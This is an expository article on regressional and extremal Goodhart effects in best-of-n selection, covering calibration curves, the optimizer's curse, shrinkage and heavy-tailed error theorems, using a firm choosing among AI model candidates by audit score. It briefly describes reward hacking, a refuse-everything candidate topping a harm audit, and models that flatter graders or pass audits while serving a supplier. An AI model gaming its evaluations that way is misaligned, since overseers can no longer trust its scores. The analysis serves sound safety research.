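# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects: when picking the best-scoring option still picks a good one

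## Proxies, selection and the two ways they fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. It began as a remark about monetary policy, but researchers in machine learning and AI safety now use the name for failures that arise when someone optimises a measurable proxy for what they really want. Two of these failures, the regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, can arise from simply picking the best-scoring option from a list. Under the regressional effect, the winner is worse than its score suggests, though usually still a good pick. Under the extremal effect, the options with the very highest scores can be worse than those with merely high ones.

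Suppose a firm has trained 64 candidate versions of an AI model, which differ in random seed, training data and stopping point. The firm wants to ship the candidate that will behave best with real users over the coming year, but nobody can observe that today. So it scores each candidate on an audit, a fixed set of test conversations, and ships the top scorer. Whether the firm would have done better to train 640 candidates and ship the top scorer among those depends on the kind of errors in the audit scores.

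### The terms

The quality the firm cares about is the goal, V. The audit score is the proxy, U. The gap between them is the error, X, so U = V + X. The firm sees only U. Some of X is luck, such as which conversations were in the battery, and some comes from traits that raise the audit score but that real users don't value. The definition doesn't require X to average zero or to be unrelated to V, and most disagreement about Goodhart effects is about how X is distributed and how it relates to V.

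Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a straight line fits the relation between U and V across all the options. Selection means choosing among existing options by their score without changing them. In best-of-n selection, the chooser draws n options and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger selection. Another way to measure the strength is by the share of options kept, or by log2(n) bits, where each bit is one doubling of the pool. Keeping one of the firm's 64 candidates means keeping about 1.6% of them, or applying six bits of selection.

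The same arithmetic applies to choosing among many answers from a single model. People can judge whether an answer is helpful or accurate, but this is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that the company therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human preferences and uses its predictions as the proxy. Best-of-n means sampling n answers and returning the one with the highest predicted preference.

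Developers can optimise the same proxy harder with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of only selecting among its answers. Reinforcement learning has no n to count, so researchers use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another (here, the distribution of answers after optimisation from the one before). For best-of-n, it equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n in natural units (nats). At n = 64 that is 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits, which is less than the 6 bits for a random draw from the top 1/64 of the distribution. The two differ because the best of 64 draws falls outside the top 1/64 about 37% of the time. KL divergence grows slowly with n, and OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000.

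### Goodhart's remark and Garrabrant's four types

In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt money supply targets to control inflation. Each country tended to target the monetary aggregate (a particular definition of the money stock) that had tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, he remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited empirical observation behind it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern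 wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither wording explains why the regularity fails. In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the name "Goodhart's law" covered at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined them more carefully.

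**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting for a high proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high audit score probably has a high V and probably also a high X, so the firm should expect its V to fall short of its score. Candidates above a high cut-off still have a higher expected V than candidates in general. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because every inexact measure has it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate it with what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. In their example, a coach who drafts a basketball team on height alone gets players who are better than average but worse than the coach had hoped from the general trend.

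**Extremal Goodhart.** Options with an extreme score may be very different from the ordinary options on which anyone observed the link between score and goal. This can happen in two ways. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, somebody fitted a simple relationship to ordinary data, where the terms they left out were small, and selection then moves into a region where those terms are large. In a change of regime, the relationship learned from ordinary cases was correct for those cases and a different one holds past some threshold a:

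V = U + x where U ≤ a, and V = U + y where U > a

Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relationship between measured speed and storm damage changes at that point. If x and y are fixed numbers and y is smaller, the goal drops by x − y at the threshold and then rises again with the score. So the definition alone does not imply that the hardest selection gives the worst result. Whether it does depends on what happens beyond the threshold.

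In the firm's case, suppose the audit counts harmful answers. Among ordinary candidates, those that give fewer harmful answers tend to be better products. But a candidate that refuses every request is useless, and it still gets the top score because it gives no harmful answers.

The other two types involve more than choosing from a list. In causal Goodhart, the chooser intervenes to raise the proxy, and this breaks the proxy's link to the goal, as when the firm trains its candidates on the audit questions. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the chooser's reliance on the proxy, as when an outside supplier builds a candidate that passes the audit but serves the supplier. If the firm only picks among models it already has and nobody games the audit, it faces only the regressional and extremal effects.

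Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation increases, the regressional type tends to appear first, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial types. This ordering is rough, and they offer it in an informal survey without proof. They add that the extremal type often appears with little or no warning, since weak optimisation may never reach the region where the proxy breaks down. A proxy's good record under mild selection is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

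### What best-of-n takes from the calibration curve

How much good or harm selection does depends on the calibration curve Q(u), which gives the expected value of the goal among candidates at rank u. The rank u orders all possible candidates by their audit score U, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so u = 0.99 is the 99th percentile. If the audit is any good, the curve rises over most of its length.

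The winner of a best-of-n contest ranks below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the expected goal of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The formula is a weighted average of the curve, with more of the weight at the right-hand end as n grows. At n = 1 every rank counts equally, and V(1) is what a random pick would give. At n = 64 about 47% of the weight is above the 99th percentile. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity and traces it to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), which had converted reward-model scores to ranks in the same way. Ranks are enough here because stretching or squeezing the score scale never changes which option scores highest.

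What does one more candidate add? Gui and colleagues give the exact answer:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the chance that the first n candidates all rank below u and the new one ranks above it, so that adding the new candidate moves the winner's rank past u. The expected goal then changes by however much the calibration curve rises or falls between the old winner's rank and the new one's, and most of these jumps happen near rank 1 − 1/n. Since the factor is never negative, adding a candidate can lower the expected goal only if the curve falls somewhere, and for large n only a fall near the top matters much.

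Khalaf and colleagues present four shapes as the only ones V(n) can take as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (the pattern they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues prove a looser claim, that V(n) has no more turning points than the calibration curve. The looser claim is more reliable because it allows for shapes that the list leaves out. For example, if an audit found a band of bad candidates between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles and good ones above it, best-of-n would improve, get worse, and then slowly improve again once n passed several hundred.

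### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Two invented audits illustrate the problem. In both, a goal value of 0 is useless and 1 is about as good as a candidate gets. In the noisy audit, each candidate's goal equals its rank plus random scatter, so the curve is the straight line Q(u) = u. In the faulty audit, the goal equals the rank exactly, except that the top 1% are the candidates that refuse everything, and their goal is 0. If the scatter in the noisy audit has a standard deviation of about 0.1, the correlation between rank and goal is 0.94 in both audits.

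| Candidates drawn (n) | Expected goal of the winner, noisy audit | Expected goal of the winner, faulty audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

A firm with the faulty audit would do best choosing from nine or ten candidates. With 64, it does barely better than a random pick, and with 69 or more it does worse. The firm can't detect this from the correlation, which averages over all the options, because the fault affects only one in a hundred of them. But picking the best-scoring of 64 selects a faulty option nearly half the time.

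The invented fault is extreme, but smoother errors can have the same effect. In one set of simulations, Gui and colleagues made the audit noise larger for low-quality options than for high-quality ones. Four of the six cases showed a clear decline as n grew, and in the worst of them best-of-n ended up below random selection. Rank accuracy, which measures how well the scores order the options, was still as high as 0.828 in one of the failing cases, so a developer who checked only that number would probably have been satisfied.

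Correlation is still useful, since a higher correlation generally means a better pick when n is small. But predicting what happens when n is large requires knowing the shape of the curve at its upper end, which correlation doesn't determine.

### Does ordinary noise deserve the name?

There is a dispute over whether the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law. Suppose that score and goal are imperfectly related, but the expected goal rises with the score throughout its range. Then a chooser loses nothing by targeting the score. Targeting leaves the score exactly as imperfect a measure as it was before, so Strathern's sentence is false in this case, and the regularity Goodhart spoke of has not collapsed either. On this reading, "regressional Goodhart" is just a name for the fact that an imperfect measure prevents perfect optimisation.

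The history supports the objectors. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. Demski and Garrabrant say that people interpreting Goodhart's remark most often have the adversarial type in mind. Goodhart's later work fits that reading. In *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean data and then applies it to people who can alter their recorded characteristics, at a cost, to get a better prediction. The error they call Goodhart bias comes entirely from this manipulation. The essay *Goodhart as epistemologist* argues that replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure" lost a good deal of the original meaning. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure.

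The wider usage also has some justification. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and in one sense ordinary noise does produce that. If score and goal follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation within the top 1% of scorers is only about 0.54, so the score is a poor guide to which of these top scorers is best. But the line that predicts the goal from the score is unchanged, and the firm still does better in expectation by shipping the highest scorer than any other. The correlation shrinks because the scores in this group are so close together.

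The objectors seem right about the word, but the label has stuck. Using it may lead people to conclude that selecting harder must eventually backfire, though ordinary noise gives no reason to think so.

### Three views of selecting harder

The optimistic view is that audit errors mostly resemble ordinary noise. In that case the calibration curve keeps rising, and the firm should pick the top scorer from as large a pool as it can afford, while expecting the winner to fall short of its score. A more pessimistic view is that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough that the highest scores come to reflect them, and extreme selection ends up no better than a random pick. The third view is that the relationship between score and quality may change at scores higher than anyone has seen, so that past some point harder selection makes the choice worse,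 possibly worse than random.

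## The case for selecting hard when errors are ordinary noise

On the optimistic view, the errors in the firm's audit are ordinary noise, unrelated to quality and about equally large for every candidate. In the simplest model, quality and error both follow normal distributions, and the firm can calculate how much it gains by selecting harder and how far the winner's quality will fall short of its score.

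### What a score predicts

Measure V and X from their averages, so that 0 is an average candidate, and call their variances σ_V² and σ_X². The firm sees a score u and wants to know E[V | U = u], the average goal among candidates with that score. It could guess that the goal is some fixed fraction k of the score. The guess is off by V − kU, and the right k is the one that leaves this remainder uncorrelated with the score:

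Cov(V − kU, U) = σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_X²) = 0

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

For jointly normal variables, zero correlation implies independence. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, including the very highest, and so

E[V | U = u] = k·u

The fraction k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and it equals the square of the correlation between score and goal. As long as the options differ in quality, k is above zero and the expected goal value rises linearly with the score, without limit.

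Because k is below 1, the expected goal is closer to average than the score is, an effect called regression to the mean. A score of 3 can come from a candidate of quality 2 with good luck or one of quality 4 with equally bad luck. Candidates of quality 2 are much more common, so most candidates that score 3 were lucky. Their scores overstated their quality, which doesn't change between the audit and the launch. Likewise, the lowest scorers are on average better than they look.

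### An audit that is half luck

In a fairly poor audit, luck might contribute as much variance to the score as quality does. Then k = 1/2, the correlation between score and goal is 0.71, and every candidate's expected goal is half its score.

To see what selection achieves, the firm needs the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This average has no exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several accurate ways to compute it. The average is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. Scores in this audit have a standard deviation √2 times that of the goal, so the winner's expected score is √2 times these values, and the expected value of its goal is half its expected score. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the goal.

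| Candidates drawn (n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected goal | Expected goal of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 640 | 4.39 | 2.20 | 3.11 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

Both the winner's quality and its shortfall grow with n. The winner among 10 candidates is 1.09 worse than its score, and the winner among 10,000 is 2.72 worse. But at every n the winner's quality is 71% of what a chooser with perfect information would get, so the growing shortfall alone doesn't show that selection is going badly wrong.

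Harder selection also makes a bad pick less likely. In the equal-variance case with n candidates, the chance that the winner is worse than an average candidate is exactly 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for 10 candidates and 1% for 100.

The limit on selection here is diminishing returns. The expected maximum of n draws stays below √(2 ln n), which grows slowly. Even with ten billion candidates, the expected maximum is only about 6.45, and the winner's expected goal would be about 4.6.

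If the firm trained 640 candidates instead of 64, the winner's expected quality would rise by about 0.54 standard deviations. Whether that justifies training 576 more models depends on the firm's budget. The firm could also audit the same 64 candidates a second time, with independent errors, and average the two scores. This would halve the error variance, raise the correlation between score and quality to 0.82, and increase the winner's expected quality from 1.66 to 1.91 standard deviations. With a single audit, the firm would need almost 180 candidates to get the same gain. So even when errors are ordinary noise, more selection isn't always the best way to spend the money.

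### The top scorer is rarely the best option

When people say that a measure stops working at the top, they may mean that the top scorer isn't the best option, that the score and the goal are less correlated among top scorers, or that harder selection gives worse results. In the normal model, the first two claims are true and the third is false.

In *Why the tails come apart*, Gregory Lewis discusses why the top option on one measure is so rarely the top option on a related one. The tallest basketball players aren't the best, and the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best of their time. One possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm, for example if extreme height makes a basketball player less agile. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but he doubts they could explain a pattern he sees almost everywhere.

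His more general explanation starts from a scatter plot of two correlated variables, where the points form roughly an ellipse with rounded ends. Because of that rounding, the point furthest to the right is a little below the highest point. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but its ends stay round. With enough points to fill out the ends, the point with the highest value of one variable usually won't have the highest value of the other.

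Lewis also explains the pattern by supposing that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Suppose that ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably close to average in conscientiousness, because a group of ten is unlikely to include anyone who is exceptional in that too. There might be 500 people who are 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about ten of them will be at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those few end up richer than a typical member of the smartest group. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, although the smartest group is richer on average.

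In this model the goal (wealth) is the sum and the proxy (intelligence) is one of its parts, the reverse of U = V + X. But the correlation is again 0.71, and for normal variables the chance that one option ranks first on both the proxy and the goal depends only on the correlation and the number of options. With 100 candidates, the audit's top scorer is the best candidate a little less than one time in four. For any correlation below 1, that chance falls towards zero as the pool grows.

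Lewis illustrates the size of the effect with someone 4 standard deviations above average on a factor, who is expected to be only 2 above average on the outcome. He says this follows from an R-squared of 0.5, but it follows from a correlation of 0.5. With an R-squared of 0.5, as in the firm's audit, the expected outcome is 2.8 standard deviations above average.

None of this gives the firm a reason to pick someone else. Some other candidate is probably better than the top scorer, but the scores don't show which one. In Lewis's words, "your best bet remains your estimate". He suggests that the effect might matter when someone can divide resources among several options, as a donor can with charities. A firm that ships one model doesn't have that choice.

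### The correlation shrinks among the best scorers

Across all candidates, the correlation between score and goal is 0.71. Among the top scorers it is much lower, while their average goal is much higher:

| Candidates kept | Correlation within the group | Average goal in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Statisticians call this range restriction. As in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, it happens because the top scores lie close together. The standard deviation of scores among the top 1% here is only 31% of that among all candidates, while the goal still varies just as much around its predicted value.

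Extreme scores don't cause this. In the middle tenth of the list, between the 45th and 55th percentiles, the correlation is only about 0.07, because those scores are even closer together. That low correlation doesn't mean the audit breaks down for average candidates.

Some formal work on Goodhart's law uses the correlation within the selected group as its test. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with independent normal error this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes more extreme, but "extremely slowly", which they describe as a very weak Goodhart's law. Their formula is an approximation for the limit of extreme selection and is inaccurate at ordinary strengths. For the top 1% of the firm's candidates, it gives about 0.44, while the exact value is 0.30.

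The within-group correlation matters to a firm that has already narrowed its list to a few finalists, because new evidence about them is worth paying for. But it doesn't show whether narrowing the list was a good idea.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore look at the expected goal as well. They introduce the term "benign" Goodhart for cases where the correlation within the selected group approaches zero while the expected goal approaches its maximum. A normally distributed goal has no maximum, so the expected goal keeps growing, as in the firm's audit.

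They also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for the covariance between them. For a high score threshold m, they find that

E[V | U > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

They prove this for a > b, where the goal varies more than the error. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the expected goal rises with the score whenever a + c, the covariance between score and goal, is positive. So if everything is jointly normal, the firm only has to know that its audit correlates positively with quality. If that holds for ordinary candidates, expected quality also rises with the audit score among extreme ones.

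When a firm picks the best of n candidates, a positive covariance between goal and error, meaning that the audit tends to overrate good candidates, raises the expected goal. With a = b = 1, a covariance of 0.5 raises the expected goal of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.17, and a covariance of −0.5 lowers it to 1.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that a positive covariance lowers the expected goal, but they hold the score threshold fixed instead of the number of candidates, and a positive covariance lets more candidates clear any given threshold.

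### How far beyond the normal distribution this extends

Real audit errors are never exactly normal, so it matters how much of the argument depends on normality. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom established the condition under which a higher signal is better news about the underlying quantity, whatever that quantity's distribution. Chambers and Healy summarise his result in *Updating Toward the Signal*. When the error is independent of the quantity and adds to it, the condition is that the error's density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards.

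To see why, compare two possible goals for a candidate, a low one v₁ and a high one v₂. If f is the density of the error, the evidence in favour of v₂ from a score u is the ratio

f(u − v₂) / f(u − v₁)

If log f is concave, this ratio never falls as u rises. A higher score therefore either shifts probability from lower goals to higher ones or leaves it unchanged, so the calibration curve never falls. As a result, adding a candidate never lowers the winner's expected goal.

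The normal, uniform, logistic and exponential distributions are all log-concave. The result requires nothing of the goal, which can be skewed, lumpy or heavy-tailed.

Selection can still become useless, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out a case where the goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, which only just counts as concave. If the error has the same standard deviation as the goal, the expected goal rises with the score until the score reaches 1. About 28% of candidates score higher than that, and their expected goal stays at 0.74, so a candidate that scores 5 is no better in expectation than one that scores 1.1. Selecting harder among these candidates does no harm, but the firm would be wasting the money it spent on doing so.

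If the error distribution is not log-concave, a higher score does not guarantee a better expected candidate, even when errors are bounded. Suppose quality is normally distributed and an otherwise perfect audit has a bug that adds five points to one candidate in fifty. A score of 2.5 nearly always belongs to a very good candidate, while a score of 5 nearly always belongs to an average candidate affected by the bug. Chambers and Healy note that such reversals are possible even when errors are symmetric around zero and larger errors are rarer. For any goal confined to a limited range, one can construct an error distribution of this kind in which some lower score indicates a better expected result than some higher one.

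Chambers and Healy show that regression to the mean requires different assumptions from those that justify picking the top scorer. If the goal and an independent error both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions, the expected goal always lies between the average and the score. But if candidates come in two clusters, one good and one bad, the expected goal for a score just below the good cluster can be higher than the score. Picking the top scorer can be right when the usual correction for luck would be wrong, and vice versa.

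### The optimizer's curse

Even when an audit is unbiased, the candidate it scores highest disappoints on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that selection causes this disappointment. Suppose that each candidate's error averages zero in any given pool. The winner has the highest score, so its score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate. On average, the best candidate's score equals its quality, which is at least as high as the winner's quality. The winner's score must therefore be at least as high as its quality on average, whatever the distribution of the errors.

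The winner's score overstates its true value most when the options are equally good. If three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the excess averages 0.85. With 30 such options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The chooser loses nothing, since any other pick would have been as good.

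When the options really differ, the best one tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values stand a fixed distance apart, but the disappointment figures in their paper were too low. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new ones:

| Distance between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
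| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a distance of 1 the original paper had 0.22, so the disappointment is more persistent than early readers would have thought.

Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes estimates over-optimistic but doesn't make decisions bad. That is right when all the options went through the same audit, but over-optimism can lead to a bad decision when the firm compares the winner with something outside the pool. Suppose the firm already sells a model with a long track record and a known quality of 2.0. The best of 64 new candidates scores about 3.3, but its expected quality is 1.66, so the firm should keep the old model.

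### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, a probability distribution for how good the options are likely to be before anyone scores them. The chooser uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected value, then ranks the options by expected value. In the normal model, the expected value is the score multiplied by k. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the average.

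Even an unbiased score needs correcting. An unbiased audit would be right on average if it were repeated many times on the same candidate. But the firm knows only the score when it chooses, so it needs an estimate that is right on average across candidates with that score. The shrunken estimate does this, so the winner is, on average, as good as estimated.

Estimating k is hard when nobody can observe quality. The firm can audit the same candidates twice with different test conversations. If the errors in the two audits are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals k, which would be about 0.5 in the firm's case. But this method only accounts for chance errors, so if some candidates have a flattering style that impresses the graders in both audits and doesn't help users, the firm will count the style as quality and shrink the scores too little.

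Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post complain about this dependence on the prior, and one of them suspects that the correction could hide old mistakes. The complaint is fair about the forecast. But a wrong k doesn't change the choice as long as it is the same for every candidate, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option ranks first. Another commenter on the post gives an example with ten boxes of coins. Each label gives the number of coins in the box plus the roll of one die minus the roll of another. One box has a label of 50 and one-sided dice, so it certainly contains 50 coins. The other nine use 20-sided dice and have labels from 36 to 60, but each contains 45 coins. A careful chooser could have suspected that these nine boxes hardly differ, because their labels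 vary about as much as the dice alone would make them vary. Shrinkage therefore pulls the estimate for the box marked 60 almost all the way back to the nine labels' average of 48.6, which leaves the box marked 50 with the highest estimate.

Denrell and Liu made a similar point about people in a 2012 paper, cited in the forum discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*. If reliability varies enough among performers, the very top performers aren't the most impressive, because an extreme result is a sign of unreliability. The firm would run this risk if it audited some candidates on 50 conversations and others on 5,000, because the short audits would produce most of the top scores.

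The other remedy is to measure the winner again, in a second audit with independent errors. The winner of 100 candidates would average 3.55 on the first audit and 1.77, its true expected quality, on the second. This method needs no prior, and machine learning researchers do much the same when they keep a test set apart from the data they used to choose a model. However, the firm must not use the second score to choose the winner. If it re-tests its ten best candidates and ships whichever does best, that candidate's new score is again too high.

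### When to take the highest score

Garrabrant advised a chooser who faces only the regressional effect to take the option with the largest proxy value. This is good advice if the scores are about equally reliable and the error is independent of quality and log-concave. These conditions are easy to believe for part of the audit error. Suppose the firm grades each test conversation as a pass or a fail and draws the conversations at random, separately for each candidate. Then a candidate with more passes always has a higher expected pass rate, whatever the mix of candidates. Luck in the draw therefore can't make harder selection worse for the firm on average, and a longer audit reduces that luck.

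The assumptions are much less likely to hold for errors that come from a candidate's own traits. A longer audit of the same kind doesn't reduce these errors, and they need not follow a normal distribution. They may be rare and very large, or larger for bad candidates than for good ones. The candidates with the most misleading traits may also be too rare to appear among the first 64, so the firm could decide to train 640 without any sign of them in its data.

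## The case that rare large errors decide the outcome

The argument for selecting hard assumed that the probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that much slower declines are common in language, networks and economics. Such heavy-tailed errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection, even if they average zero and are unrelated to quality.

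Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa make this argument in the online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. A later paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), contains the theorems and uses its title as the term for cases where extreme selection serves the goal no better than a random choice would.

### A compromise or one large part

Suppose the goal and the error both follow a standard normal distribution and add up to a score of 8. They could be 4 and 4, or 8 and 0. The even split is about nine million times as likely, because a normal density shrinks by a larger factor with each step away from the mean, so one deviation of 8 is far rarer than two deviations of 4 together. A high score therefore comes from a goal value and an error that are both fairly large.

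In this case, both parts follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It looks much like the normal distribution in the middle, but the chance of exceeding a large value t falls only as 1/t³. For a sum of 8, a split of 8 and 0 is about three times as likely as 4 and 4. For a sum of 20, a split of 20 and 0 is 77 times as likely as 10 and 10. Moving one part from 10 to 20 lowers the probability much less than requiring the other part to reach 10 as well, which would be a second rare event.

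The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two patterns, where all ways of splitting a given sum into positive parts are equally likely. With heavier tails, a very large sum comes almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error.

Selection can still work when errors are heavy-tailed. If goal and error have the same heavy-tailed distribution, half of the extreme scorers are flukes and the other half are as good as they look, so the average goal value is half the score. Selection fails when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example where the same amount of selection, applied to each separately, would raise the goal only half as much as the error. Selecting on the score then yields an expected gain in the goal that vanishes at extreme scores. This result depends on the kind of tail. If both tails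 fall as 1/t³ and the goal has half the scale of the error, about one extreme scorer in nine is still excellent, and the average goal value keeps growing with the score.

### When the gain disappears and when it doesn't

Kwa and colleagues model selection as keeping every option whose score is at least t, and then let t grow. Their Theorem 5 gives conditions for failure. The goal V and the error X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. There are two further conditions:

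- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X. In other words, a large sum of two errors nearly always comes from one of them alone. Power laws and the log-normal distribution qualify.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions,

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

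The main step of the proof concerns options of ordinary quality. To reach a score of t, an option of quality v needs an error of at least t − v. When t is very large and the error is heavy-tailed, an error of at least t − 2, which an option of quality 2 needs, is hardly more likely than an error of at least t, which an option of quality 0 needs. Good and mediocre options therefore reach t almost equally often, so reaching it is almost no evidence that an option is good rather than mediocre. The rest of the proof shows that options of exceptional quality are too rare to change the average.

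The requirement that p exceed 1 ensures that excellent options are rare enough not to raise the average. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ and the goal does so with probability t⁻³·⁵. At a score of 10,000, only about one option in a hundred scores that high because of its quality. But that option is worth about 10,000, so it adds at least 100 to the average. The average goal value therefore keeps growing with the score, even though nearly every top scorer scores high because of error. If the goal's exponent is 4.5 instead, excellent options become rare faster than their value grows, and the gain disappears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation among top scorers turns negative whenever the error has the heavier power-law tail, but their formula gives a positive correlation when the two exponents differ by less than one, which agrees with this calculation.

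Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. Again V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit. If the error's tail is so light that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0, then

E[V | V + X > t] → ∞ as t → ∞

Normal errors satisfy this condition, and it doesn't matter what kind of tail the goal has. Neither theorem covers exponential errors. If the goal is standard normal and the error has an exponential tail with scale 1, the expected goal levels off at one standard deviation above average.

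Heavy-tailed error is also harmless when the goal has an even heavier tail. Thomas and Kwa show this by swapping V and X in their first theorem. Extreme selection then leaves the error at its average, so the gains in score are gains in the goal. For power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1, whereas selecting only top scorers usually weakens the correlation. This might apply to a search for something like a scientific breakthrough, if the best options are thousands of times better than typical ones and the judges' mistakes are moderate.

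*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies this to a plan for safety research in which an AI generates many proposals and people keep the ones they rate highest. If the value of the proposals is light-tailed, the rating errors must be light-tailed too for this to select good proposals. If the value is heavy-tailed, the errors can be too, but not much more so. Nobody knows which kind of tail the value has, so Thomas and Kwa advise making the rating errors light-tailed.

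### Three outcomes when the goal has a ceiling

A firm's goal often has a best possible value. In that case the goal can't have the heavier tail, and Gui and colleagues show that independent error leads to one of three outcomes. The outcome depends on how fast the logarithm of the error's density f falls at large errors:

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) ln f(t)

Suppose a candidate has a very high score s. One more unit of quality reduces the error needed to reach s by one unit, which makes the score more likely by a factor of roughly e to the power ψ(s). The behaviour of ψ at extreme scores therefore determines how strongly a high score indicates a good candidate.

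The simplest case is a yes-or-no goal, where a candidate is either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0). With ln-odds meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, Gui and colleagues give the exact relation:

ln-odds(good, given score s) = ln-odds(good) + ∫ ψ(t) dt, from t = s − 1 to t = s

If half of all candidates are good, the odds are even, so the first term on the right is 0. For normal error with a standard deviation of 1, ψ(t) = t, so the log-odds are s − 1/2 and grow without limit. For Laplace error with scale 1, which has an exponential tail on each side, ψ is 1 at every positive error, so the log-odds stop rising at 1, a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. For Student's t with three degrees of freedom, ψ(t) = 4t/(3 + t²), which shrinks towards 0 at large errors, so the probability falls back towards 0.5 as s grows.

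| Score | Chance of a good candidate, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

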